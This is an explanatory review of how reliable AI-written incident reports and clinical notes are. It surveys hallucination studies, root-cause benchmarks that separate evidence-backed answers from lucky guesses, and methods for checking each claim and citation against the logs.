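| Method | Invented events | Errors in times or order | Missing critical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21.4% | 25.8% | – |
| Organised evidence and automatic check | 6.1% | 11.2% | – |
| Fixed template, with no free writing | 5.2% | – | 22.5% |

(A dash means that the paper's text doesn't give the figure.) A template that fills fixed sentences with data rarely invents anything, but it can't include facts that its designers didn't anticipate. A single error rate would hide this trade-off.

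These figures may not be typical. The language model was LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023. The researchers checked the reports against the defence system's output, which can be wrong, rather than against the raw logs. In their worked example, the system was 78 per cent confident about which stage the attack had reached. If it had picked the wrong stage, a report that repeated the mistake would have counted as faithful. The program that rejected bad reports used the same score that the researchers later used to measure quality, which guaranteed some of the improvement.

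### Doctors' notes

Studies in medicine have larger samples. Many doctors use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's file. This is similar to writing an incident report, because the software has to turn a recorded event into a written account that other people will act on.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of California, Davis in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18 per cent of those drafts and invented content in 11.5 per cent. In 9.3 per cent, the scribe had misattributed real information from the visit or included it by accident. The doctors reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3 per cent), a doctor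 rated at least one error as a potentially serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected it.

Some of the examples resemble errors that Google's analysts have seen. One draft listed anxiety medication for the patient that the patient's spouse was actually taking. Another listed a blood test in one week, when the doctor wanted it one week before the follow-up visit. A third added an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, contrary to the treatment plan.

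The doctors had volunteered for the trial. They judged notes on their own patients from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could easily have missed an invented remark that sounded like something they would say. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies compare notes with recorded transcripts. The omission rate also depends on the individual doctor, because the survey defined an omission as information that the doctor would have included without the AI.

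Ontario's government had 20 AI scribe products tested on two simulated consultations, and all 20 showed some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The province's auditor general published the result in 2026. Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected that the audit described scribes from 2024 and that better ones had since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The same objection applies to the Davis trial, which took place in 2024 and was published in April 2026.

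### What is missing for current models

There appears to be no published error rate for incident reports written by the models in use in autumn 2026. The rates from Google, Davis and the simulated attacks are all for models released in 2024 or earlier, though two of the three studies came out in 2026. The phone-forensics study by Das and colleagues is also from 2026, but its reports describe what is on a device rather than what happened in an incident.

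Companies that use these tools may not know their own error rates either. Okada (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, says that current tools for drafting security reports lack an explicit mechanism for evaluating them. Independent validation is also difficult, at least in medicine, because the products are proprietary and differ from one another, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. That study's own safety check relied on clinicians auditing their notes.

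Newer models are much better at repeating what a text states outright, so a new version of the Google study would probably find fewer wrong names and invented steps. Errors involving abandoned hypotheses may be harder to eliminate. To spot an abandoned hypothesis, a model has to work out that a later entry undermines an earlier one, and newer models still do badly on some tasks that require inference from a text.

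### Why the rates can't be averaged

There are several old rates and no current one. The table shows why combining the old rates into a rough overall figure would be meaningless.

| Study | Rate | Percentage of what? | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 42% with factual errors | Comparisons in which an analyst mentioned one | Analysts' tickets |
| Phan and colleagues | 32% unsupported, with a plain prompt | Claims | Output of a defence system |
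| Das and colleagues | 23% unsupported | Claims | Data from a phone |
| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% with invented content | Notes | Doctors' knowledge of the visit |
| Ontario's test | 100% with some inaccuracy | Products | Two simulated consultations |

The same errors can produce a rate many times higher when counted per note rather than per sentence. Asgari and colleagues, whose work *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises, had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They classed 1.47 per cent of the sentences as hallucinated. That is far lower than the 11.5 per cent at Davis, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence independently has a 1.47 per cent chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853ⁿ, which is 14 per cent for 10 sentences, 26 per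 cent for 20 and 45 per cent for 40. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower these figures, but the software in the two studies could easily be of similar quality.

Studies also define hallucinations differently. According to *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, some count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and broader clinical inconsistencies. Rates can conflict even within one paper. Phan and colleagues define an unsupported claim and an invented event in almost the same way, as a claim that matches nothing in the evidence, yet they report rates for the fixed template of 28 per cent for unsupported claims and 5.2 per cent for invented events. The paper doesn't state what the second figure is a percentage of, so readers can't reconcile the two.

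Error rates also depend on which incidents a study samples. Google's researchers found omissions in 62 per cent of comparisons for malware cases, but in 23 per cent for cloud break-ins. Studies can differ even more in the task they set. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, judged only 26.4 per cent of 375 predicted causes of cloud outages correct, but they had removed the cause from the text they gave the models. Those models had to infer the cause, whereas the tickets given to Gemini often stated it.

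Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the definition, the unit and the reviewers stay the same. The Google study supports the conclusion that analysts complained about facts far more often with Gemini's summaries than with human ones, whatever the absolute rates.

An organisation that wants to know how often its own AI drafts contain errors has to check a sample of them, and a small sample can mislead. If 5.3 per cent of drafts contained a serious error, as in the Davis trial, about one in 15 random samples of 50 drafts would include no drafts with serious errors.

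## Can an AI name the right cause without having found the evidence?

Reviewers who count causal errors will find none in an account that names the right cause, even if the model guessed. Suppose an AI system had correctly blamed the payment outage on the lower connection limit. The log doesn't show the payment service running out of connections, which is the step that would link the limit to the time-outs. The report would read the same whether the model had found that step in the database's own measurements or had just picked the most suspicious entry in the log.

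*Root cause analysis* is the search for the fault that caused the observed symptoms. Researchers test language models on it with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. An early one, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), has 335 failures from three business systems and 68 GB of telemetry. In January 2025 the best entry on its leaderboard, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34 per cent of the failures. Later systems solve several times as many. But OpenRCA's scoring only compares the model's answer (the time, component or reason of the failure, or a combination of these) with an answer key, so it doesn't measure how the model reached the answer.

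### How far guessing can get

One of OpenRCA's three systems belongs to a telecommunications company. Its failures have five possible reasons, and the model receives the list. If a question asks only for the reason for one failure, a random guess is right one time in five, and a model that knows which reasons are common will usually do better.

Suppose a model finds the evidence in a share *e* of cases and always answers those correctly, and guesses correctly in a share *g* of the rest. Its score is *e* + (1 − *e*)*g*. A score of 60 per cent could come from a model that finds the evidence in 60 per cent of cases and never guesses right, or from one that finds it in 20 per cent and guesses right in half of the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

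Even a crude program can score well. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, wrote one that counts alerts and names the component with the most as the cause. On four widely used public benchmarks, it performed about as well as advanced methods, and sometimes better. On one set of failures in a ticket-booking system, it ranked the right component first in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for an advanced method. On another set, it did so in 81 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the advanced method.

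The program did well because the faulty component usually had the most prominent symptoms in those benchmarks. In a real outage it often doesn't, since one failing database can fill the logs of every program that depends on it with errors. The researchers then built a harder benchmark, on which 11 advanced methods ranked the right component first in only 21 per cent of cases on average.

A language model can name the right cause without having found the evidence. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) warns that a root-cause label can't show whether an agent reasoned from evidence or had "keyword luck". Its benchmark of 400 failures therefore also gives agents credit for the key evidence their reasoning covers.

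### Breaking a system on purpose

To grade the evidence, researchers need to know how the fault led to the symptom. After a real outage, people may disagree about that, so researchers break a test system themselves, for example by slowing its network or changing a setting. With this method, called *fault injection*, they know what they changed, where and when.

Many injected faults have no effect that a user would notice. A system may, for instance, repair itself by moving work from a blocked machine to a free one before anything goes wrong. Fang, Zhang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into a copy of the ticket-booking system and kept 1,430 cases, all with a measurable effect on users' requests. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe software that helps screen out faults without the expected effects. It restores the test system to a clean state, confirms that it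 works, and injects the fault. It then checks that the fault is active in the intended component, that the component fails as expected, and that any expected symptom elsewhere appears. The team discarded 46 of 800 planned faults because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms.

Real logs may also contain duds, meaning faults that did no harm, so finding a fault in the log doesn't show that it caused the outage.

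Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, used injected faults to label the *propagation path*, the chain of steps by which a fault reached the place where the symptom appeared. Their labelling protocol, PAVE, relies on what they call forward verification, which means reasoning from the known cause to its effects. For the payment outage, the steps might look like this:

1. Lower the connection limit to 20 on a test copy of the shop.
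2. Check whether the number of open connections then reaches 20 and stays there.
3. Check whether payment requests start waiting for a free connection.
4. Check whether the waiting requests time out.

The researchers work forwards, so they only have to check that each expected effect occurred. If the telemetry confirms every step, they know the path. Working backwards from the time-outs is harder, because a slow database, a network fault or a bad release could each explain them.

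OpenRCA 2.0 has 500 failures labelled in this way. On average across 11 models, the answer named exactly the right set of root causes in 20.7 per cent of cases. It included at least one correct component in 76.0 per cent, but linked that component to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5 per cent. The wording suggests that both figures are shares of all cases. If so, about one in five answers with a correct component had no verified path ((76.0 − 61.5) / 76.0 = 19 per cent).

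The result doesn't seem to depend on PAVE. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) compared agents' answers with hand-marked propagation paths and found a similar gap between naming the right components and naming the right links between them.

### The exchange rate that didn't update

The conference paper *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) gives an example from accounting data. A dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, but no test has failed and no error message has appeared. The cause is a date error in a table of exchange rates, which supplies the previous day's rates to the payments table. The error then passes through the revenue table to the dashboard. The researchers also planted a false lead, a note blaming the dashboard.

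Two agents correctly name the exchange-rate table as the cause of an incident. One opened the rates and the payments and traced the connections between the tables. The other read little more than the dashboard figure and a log, and guessed. To separate them, Kwok and colleagues calculate the share of the known evidence path that each agent inspected, which is 1 for the first agent and ⅓ for the second. They count a correct answer with a share below one half as a lucky guess.

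Seven commercial models named the right cause in 48 per cent of cases on average. On average, 18 per cent of each model's correct answers were lucky guesses.

The threshold of one half is lenient. In the example, the evidence path consists of the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables, so an agent that opened only the last two would score ⅔ and pass without having seen the faulty exchange-rate table. The measure can also be too strict. It accepts only one path, so an agent that proved the cause in another way may count as a guesser. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows what the agent inspected, not whether its answer depended on it.

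They also used the measure in training, to select investigations that were both correct and supported. On new problems, the share of correct answers that were supported rose from 83.7 to 94.6 per cent, and accuracy also rose, from 29.2 to 36.7 per cent.

### Where investigations stop

Cloud-OpsBench has a stricter standard. It contains 754 failures in two test systems, an online shop and a ticket-booking service. Both run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. For each failure, the researchers listed the facts an agent must observe to prove the cause, and included alternative ways to prove it.

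In one case, the online shop's currency converter stopped receiving requests. Kubernetes forwards requests to copies of a program whose labels match a *selector*. Here the selector required a label, "env=production", that the copies didn't have. The relevant facts are:

- *M*₁: requests have nowhere to go
- *M*₂: the selector requires the label
- *M*₃: the copies lack the label
- *M*₄: a configuration file shows both the selector and the copies' labels

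The proof is complete if the agent has observed *M*₁ and either *M*₄ or both *M*₂ and *M*₃. An agent that has observed only *M*₁ and *M*₂ has incomplete evidence, but it gets a coverage score of (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75 because it has finished the first part and half of the second.

GPT-5 named both the right component and the right type of fault in 68 per cent of cases on each system. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones.

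| GPT-5's result | Online shop | Ticket booking |
|---|---|---|
| Right cause, complete evidence | about 35% | about 39% |
| Right cause, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% |
| Wrong cause, complete evidence | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong cause, incomplete evidence | about 28% | about 30% |

Almost half of GPT-5's correct answers for the online shop lacked complete evidence (33.1 / 68 = 49 per cent), as did 43 per cent of those for ticket booking. These shares are much higher than the 18 per cent in DataTrace, but DataTrace uses a looser standard, which an agent could meet with three-quarters of the evidence.

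Valid proofs missing from the accepted list are unlikely to explain most of the gap between right answers and complete evidence. Wang, Yu and colleagues read a random sample of 100 investigations by GPT-5 and two other models in which the answer was right but the evidence was incomplete. In 73 per cent, the agent had found a telling error message or event and stopped without tracing it to its source. In another 22 per cent, the agent had guessed when the evidence still allowed other explanations. Only 5 per cent had established the cause by a valid indirect route. With a sample of 100, the true figure for that last group could be roughly 2 to 11 per cent, and the researchers were auditing their own benchmark.

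Missing evidence matters more in some cases than in others. In one investigation, the selector was set to "shipping_service" and matched nothing. The agent concluded that the selector and the labels differed, but never looked at the labels, which were "shippingservice". An experienced engineer would probably have drawn the same conclusion.

In another case, a program failed to connect to its database on port 34001. The agent correctly blamed the port number without looking up the right one, 3306. But a database outage could have caused the same failure.

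In the weakest of the published examples, a product catalogue's slowest responses went from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent blamed an artificial delay in the program's code without opening the code, and it was right, because the code contained a three-second pause. But the agent had received a list of possible faults that included artificial delays, which may have helped, and an engineer has no such list after a real outage.

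Stopping at a telling message works only if the records contain one. On ticket-booking failures of medium difficulty, GPT-5 was right in 89 per cent of cases but had complete evidence in only 24 per cent. The hard cases were slow networks, lost data and overloaded processors, which left no explicit message. GPT-5 got none of them right, and the best of the 11 models got 29 per cent. The drop shows that a high score on failures with obvious clues is a poor guide to performance on failures without them. It doesn't prove that shortcuts were to blame, because the hard cases would be difficult for any investigator.

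GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may investigate more thoroughly. The software around the model also makes a large difference. The researchers ran GLM-5.1 in several kinds of agent software. On ticket booking, it collected complete evidence in 38 per cent of cases when it worked in a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and in 81 per cent when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. Accuracy rose much less, from 55 to 67 per cent, and token use rose by more than half.

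### Finding the evidence and misreading it

An agent can also collect all the evidence and still give the wrong answer. Qwen3-14B, a small model, did this in 21.7 per cent of the online-shop cases and 18.1 per cent of the ticket-booking cases. The earlier formula for guessing is therefore too generous, because it assumes that a model with the evidence always answers correctly.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning of six open models separately from their data handling by giving them ready-made alerts and a map of how the system's components were connected. The models had to state where the fault was, what type it was and which path it had taken to the symptoms. The researchers scored these separately, so a model that found the right component could still lose credit for an impossible path. Agents that used tools also had to give a reason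 for every tool call. The team compiled a list of 16 common reasoning failures from 48,000 runs and had a model judge look for them in the transcripts. According to the paper, some of these failures predict whether the final answer is correct.

Wang, Yu and colleagues sorted the mistakes they saw in Cloud-OpsBench into four broad groups, without estimating how common each one was:

| Problem | Example |
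|---|---|
| Misread evidence | The agent blames the component with the most alarming symptoms, or ignores the fact that a failed component has stopped writing logs |
| Badly directed search | The agent settles on the first abnormal component, or keeps looking after it has found decisive evidence |
| Wrong target | A program logs database errors, and the agent blames the program instead of the database |
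| Misused tool | The agent tests a connection on the wrong port, and then treats the failed test as a symptom of the outage |

The last of these would be especially hard to catch in a finished report. The agent caused the failed connection itself, but the failure did happen and is in the agent's transcript, so checking the statement against the transcript would support it.

Stronger models have such problems too. Kim, Yun and Lee (2026) tested five models on all 335 OpenRCA failures and sorted the models' mistakes into 12 types. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* summarises their results as showing that the main types appeared in both weaker and stronger models, and that better prompts alone didn't remove them.

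### The value of a correct guess

During an outage, engineers may not care how the AI arrived at its guess. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check one suspected cause and 60 minutes to search from scratch. If the AI's first guess is right 60 per cent of the time, checking it first takes 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 29 minutes on average, instead of 60. With these numbers, checking a guess first saves time on average if the guess has more than a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

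The calculation applies only if somebody checks the suggested cause, and if the check is quick and safe. Raising the connection limit on the payment service takes a minute, and an engineer can easily reverse it. Deleting a database to test an AI's suggestion that it is corrupt is not safe, because the data may be impossible to recover.

A correct label may also be too vague to act on. Engineers who hear that a program is using the wrong port still have to find out which port is right. For this reason, Wang, Yu and colleagues count a correct answer as incomplete if the agent reached it by eliminating other causes. They want the agent to have seen the faulty setting itself before anyone changes anything.

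The argument for guessing is weaker once service is back. A report written the following week is supposed to explain why the outage happened, and guessing no longer saves 31 minutes. If the guess is wrong, the company may fix something harmless and have the same outage again.

### Records that cannot settle the cause

Sometimes the records don't show which cause is the true one. The payment log, for instance, is consistent with both the lower connection limit and an overloaded database. In that case it would be unfair to mark a model down for failing to name the true cause, and worse to give it credit for naming the cause, because that would reward a guess.

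*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* tries to separate the two kinds of failure in OpenRCA. When an agent answers wrongly, a second agent receives the correct answer and tries to build a chain of evidence leading to it. The study classifies the error as a *reasoning gap* if the necessary evidence was available, and as *data ambiguity* if the second agent finds no such evidence in any source it can reach. Two engineers checked the classifications and agreed with them.

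The study acknowledges that this method probably underestimates how often the record is ambiguous. Someone who already knows the answer can often find evidence that fits it, even if that evidence fits other answers equally well. In the payment outage, an agent that knew the connection limit was to blame would point to the entry at 14:01, and the error would count as a reasoning gap. An agent that knew the database had been overloaded would find nothing about that in the log.

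A second experiment in the same study suggests that many failures were avoidable. A model turned the error reports from one part of an online-market system into written rules about which measurements point to which fault. An agent then used these rules on another part of the system, which had different components but the same layout and kinds of fault. With the same extracted evidence as before, the agent's share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1 to 35.9 per cent. Rules written from the fault names and the list of measurements alone raised it only to 19.2 per cent.

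Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, since OpenRCA grades only the result. But the agent had the same evidence as before, so a lack of evidence can't explain all the earlier failures. The agent hadn't known what the faults look like, and that knowledge is a useful kind of learned pattern.

A five-step procedure seemed to make the agent worse. One step favoured whichever anomaly began first, which isn't always the cause. In runs without any rules, the agent solved 11 cases with the procedure and 22 without it, though the difference could be chance after allowing for the number of comparisons made.

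If the record is ambiguous, the correct answer is that it doesn't establish the cause, but OpenRCA gives no credit for that answer. To decide between an overloaded database and a low connection limit, the shop's engineers would need more evidence, such as the database's own measurements or a re-run of the incident with the old limit.

### Extracting the evidence first

An agent that searches gigabytes of telemetry on its own has to write code, spot anomalies and judge what they mean, and it can make mistakes at any of these steps. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the searching to an ordinary program and uses the language model only for the judgement.

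The program works out what is normal for each measurement over the whole day, then looks for departures from it in the half-hour of the failure. The test depends on how the measurement usually behaves. For example, if a value is almost always near zero, even a tiny rise is large in relative terms, so the program also requires the rise to be of a minimum size. It records each anomaly on an *evidence card*, which lists the component, the resource affected, the time the anomaly began and the possible reasons. If several programs on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine.

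The language model receives the cards and a few read-only tools for looking up details, but it can't run code. In one telecommunications failure, sometime between 04:00 and 04:30, the program produced six cards: two for databases with brief surges in connections, two for slow programs and two for machines with busy processors. The whole service had deteriorated at 04:19, so the model ruled out the database surges, which had ended by about 04:03. The slowest program had been using too much processor time since 04:19, but its neighbour on the same machine was fine. This correctly pointed to the slow program rather than the machine.

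On OpenRCA's 335 failures, EviRCA was fully correct in 43.9 per cent of cases with one model and 40.6 per cent with another. The older methods the researchers ran on the same two models were fully correct in at most 15.2 per cent. EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than the older agent.

The choice of comparison makes the gain look larger than it is. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* cites results for another system, RCAFlow, which used an older model, and these work out to about 39 per cent over the same 335 failures. RCAFlow relies on written troubleshooting knowledge, and its scores fall to between 10 and 16 per cent without it. EviRCA also has some built-in knowledge, because someone has to describe each system's layout and list which faults can affect which resource.

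The program can also miss the evidence, and the model can't recover what was left out. The faulty component was missing from the cards in 22.5 per cent of EviRCA's failures with a single fault. For network faults in the online-market system, the figure was 89.6 per cent.

In most of the other single-fault failures, the model encountered the right component but misjudged the evidence. In 35 per cent of all single-fault failures, it chose a component further along the propagation path with stronger symptoms, which is the mistake the alert-counting program would make. In 21 per cent it chose the wrong reason, and in 14 per cent it got the path wrong.

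The two models mostly failed on the same cases. Wang, Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence was ambiguous, for example between a slow network and one that was losing data. That may be true of some cases, but the experiment with written rules suggests that both models may have failed because they lacked the same knowledge.

EviRCA makes an answer easier to check, because a reviewer can read a handful of cards instead of gigabytes of telemetry. But its scores come from OpenRCA's answer key, which contains no propagation paths, so they don't show how many of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

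## How is each statement in a report checked against the records?

To check the AI's account of the payment outage, a reviewer splits it into single statements, finds the log entries relevant to each one and gives each statement a verdict. The reviewer then goes through the log to find what the account left out.

Checking each statement by hand is simple but slow. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements about hospital patients against the patients' records, with three clinicians on each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per verdict. The researchers also built a program, VeriFact, to do the same job. It splits a text into statements, searches the record and passes the results to a *model judge*, a language model that grades the statements.

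### Splitting the account

The AI's account is one sentence: "Release 212 introduced a memory leak, which caused the time-outs; the rollback at 14:15 restored service." A single verdict on all of it would hide the fact that parts of it are true. It contains at least five statements:

1. Release 212 went out.
2. Release 212 had a memory leak.
3. The leak caused the time-outs.
4. The rollback of release 212 took place at 14:15.
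5. The rollback restored service.

The sentence implies the first and fourth statements without stating them. A reviewer who counted only explicit statements would get three, none of them supported. The same sentence can score two out of five or zero out of three, so scores for different reports are comparable only if reviewers split sentences into statements by the same rules.

Chung and colleagues split text into statements in two ways. They either cut it at the end of each sentence or had a language model rewrite it as *atomic claims*, short sentences that each state one relation between a subject and an object. Rewriting gave about 2.2 times as many statements. It also avoided giving a single verdict to a sentence that combines a true claim and a false one. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8 per cent of the sentences didn't assert anything that a reviewer could check, compared with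 0.4 per cent of the atomic claims from the same summaries. These sentences were mostly vague or incomplete, and some were instructions or questions. Engineers' notes contain similar lines, such as "Connection limit?"

But rewriting can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they had found no sign of three conditions, one of which was an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't show. Before blaming an account for a strange statement, a reviewer should check that the account makes it.

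### Finding the entries

VeriFact splits the patient's record the same way it splits the summary and stores the resulting facts in a database. For each statement, it retrieves the facts closest in wording or meaning, and a second model ranks them by relevance. The judge receives up to 50 of these facts.

The number of facts the program retrieved made more difference than any other setting the researchers tried. When it retrieved more, some verdicts changed, usually to match the clinicians'. Agreement with the clinicians was still rising at 50 facts, where hardware limits made the researchers stop. So some "not in the record" verdicts meant only that the search had missed relevant facts.

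A reviewer can read all seven entries of the payment log, but would have to search for them if they were spread through a log of 50,000 entries. Searching for "restored" or "service" to check the fifth statement would find nothing. The entry that refutes the statement records that payment time-outs continued. To find it, the reviewer also has to search for what the log would contain if the statement were false.

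Checking a statement may take more than one log record. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on simulated break-ins and worked out which records would establish each of the attacker's actions. With all logs available, 70.1 per cent of the actions that the logs could establish required at least two records. For example, to establish that the web server created a file, a reviewer might need one record showing that process 4312 created the file and another showing that process 4312 was the web server. For 63.4 per cent of the actions, more than one set of records would be enough, so a reviewer shouldn't reject evidence just because it differs from an answer key.

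### Giving the verdicts

| Statement | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release 212 went out | Deployment at 14:06 | Supported |
| It had a memory leak | A memory alarm at 14:09, but no leak | Unsupported |
| The leak caused the time-outs | Time-outs from 14:03, three minutes before the release | Contradicted |
| The rollback took place at 14:15 | Rollback at 14:15 | Supported |
| The rollback restored service | Time-outs continued after the rollback and ended at 14:24 | Contradicted |

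The log supports two of the five statements, or 40 per cent.

The second verdict is the easiest to get wrong. A leak would explain the alarm, but so would a backlog of payment requests that used up memory while waiting for a database connection. The third verdict depends on the order of events, so it assumes that the clocks agree. If the release had gone out before the time-outs began, the statement would have been unsupported instead of contradicted, because order alone doesn't establish a cause. Establishing one takes a separate causal test.

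VeriFact labels a statement "not supported" if the record contradicts it or only partly backs it, and "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention what the statement is about. For example, a doctor may add to a summary something the patient said at the bedside that isn't in the record. A reviewer can ask for the source of such a statement, but a statement that the record contradicts has to be corrected or removed.

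A program like this can catch a false cause if the record contains the true one. According to one AI-written summary, doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the patient had a breathing tube for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement as not supported. Server logs seldom contain notes that give the reason for an event.

### Finding what the account leaves out

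To check for omissions, the reviewer lists the facts that an account of the outage ought to contain, preferably before reading the account. For the payment outage, the list might be:

- The connection limit fell from 100 to 20 at 14:01.
- The time-outs began at 14:03.
- They continued after the rollback.
- They ended at 14:24, two minutes after the limit went back up.

The AI's account contains none of the four. Suppose someone deletes its three unsupported statements, leaving "Release 212 went out, and the rollback took place at 14:15." The log supports everything that remains, so the support score rises from 40 to 100 per cent. The account still doesn't mention the connection limit, and its completeness score is still zero out of four. The support score can't measure completeness, because deleting unsupported statements raises it without adding any of the missing information.

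Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact doesn't detect omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* checks for them by scoring whether AI-written clinical summaries contain particular facts.

Choosing what to list takes judgement, and an engineer who already suspects the release may not think to include the change at 14:01. A sensible precaution is to list every change made to the system shortly before the symptoms began or ended, whether or not it looks relevant.

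### A score that weighs the evidence

The simple support score treats all statements alike. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) proposes a more elaborate score for reports by AI agents that investigate technical incidents. A model judge first sorts the claims into four classes, illustrated here with examples from the payment outage.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The evidence backs the claim | Release 212 went out |
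| Ungrounded | The evidence doesn't back it | Release 212 had a memory leak |
| Contradicted | The evidence conflicts with it | The rollback restored service |
| Complementary | It offers a valid alternative view that neither repeats nor conflicts with the grounded claims | A slow card processor may also have contributed |

Each claim also has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the kind of evidence behind it. By default, a claim that matches the output of a tool, such as a log search, has a weight of 1, and an inference has 0.6. If *G*, *U*, *X* and *K* are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, the score is

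*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*)

where *ρ*, the contradiction penalty, is a number from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.5. A system using GSAR accepts a report that scores at least 0.80. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, it rewrites the report from the same evidence, and below 0.65 it sends the agents to investigate further. Rewriting costs much less than investigating again, so the middle option saves money when the evidence is good and only the text goes too far.

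With equal weights, the account of the payment outage scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.50. With the default weights and the three bad statements counted as inferences, it scores 2 / (2 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 0.625. With either set of weights, the agents have to go back to the log, which is the right decision.

With the default penalty, the formula oddly lowers the score less for a contradicted claim than for an ungrounded one of the same weight. If the judge had missed both contradictions and called all three bad statements ungrounded, the account would have scored 2 / (2 + 1.8) = 0.53 instead of 0.625. Setting *ρ* to 1 removes this effect.

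Complementary claims are another weak point. Kamelhar's worked example gives credit for the claim that "a region-wide networking event is also plausible" without listing any evidence for it. Suppose the AI added the sentence about the card processor, which has no basis in the log, to its account. If the judge accepted it as complementary at the default weight of 0.85, the score would rise to 2.85 / 4.05 = 0.70, and the system would rewrite the report instead of reopening the investigation.

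Kamelhar says the weights and thresholds need adjusting for each organisation, using reports that people have graded. His tests used short claims about Wikipedia articles and summaries based on them, so they don't show how well the score works on incidents.

### Citations

A report can save the reviewer some searching by citing a log entry for each statement, but the reviewer still has to open the entry to check that it supports the statement. Suppose the AI's account cited the memory alarm at 14:09 as evidence of the leak. The entry exists, the time is right and it concerns memory, but it doesn't show a leak.

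*APTInvestBench* requires citations, and before accepting a report, a program confirms that the agent's own searches returned every record it cites. This stops agents from inventing record numbers, but not from misreading records. Wang and colleagues give these examples from the agents' reports:

| What the cited records show | What the report claims |
|---|---|
| Two network connections about 75 minutes apart | Contact every ten minutes |
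| The creation of a scheduled task | The task later ran, or survived a restart |
| A command on a machine that contacted an internal address | An outsider tricked the server into making the request |

The second claim in each pair might be true, except in the first pair, where the records rule it out if the connections they list are the only ones. In each case, the report needed more evidence than it cited. The researchers reviewed 17 reports that mentioned a particular attacker action and found a specific unsupported detail in five. They found no further mismatch in four and couldn't reach a conclusion on the other eight. Seventeen reports are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a genuine citation doesn't guarantee that the records support the claim.

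A system can also write the whole account first, then search the log for the entry that most resembles each sentence and cite it. For "Release 212 introduced a memory leak", that entry is probably the memory alarm. Because the system chose the citation after the model wrote the sentence, the citation doesn't show where the sentence came from. The model may have written it from a learned pattern.

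A citation added after a sentence is written can still be good evidence that the sentence is true. If the entry at 14:15 records a rollback, it supports the fourth statement regardless of when the system found it. A reviewer can investigate where the sentence came from by deleting the cited entry and asking the system again, as in the test for learned patterns.

Even when the model searched before writing, the citation may not show what it used. Wang and colleagues point out that a record can appear in an agent's search results without the agent having read it in full or understood it.

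### How much of the evidence the citations preserve

The full benchmark contains 56 simulated attacks, reconstructed from published reports, and 16.4 million log records. For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues ran eleven models on ten of the attacks. Each agent started with three alerts, only one of which came from the attack. The researchers also varied which logs were available, for instance by removing all network logs or shortening the period covered.

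An attacker's action is *recoverable* if the available logs contain enough records to establish it. On average, the models' searches returned enough evidence for 44.3 per cent of the recoverable actions, but the citations in their reports supported only 25.0 per cent. The reports therefore cited enough evidence for about 56 per cent of the actions that the models could have proved (25.0 / 44.3).

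The reports preserved a smaller share of what the searches had found when an action needed two specific records (11.6 / 28.1 = 41 per cent) than when it needed only one (42.8 / 60.1 = 71 per cent):

| Records needed | Searches returned enough | Citations were enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Two | 28.1% | 11.6% |

The researchers checked 25 cases in which one agent's search had returned every record needed for an action, but its report didn't cite enough of them. The report cited some of the necessary records in 12 cases and none in the other 13.

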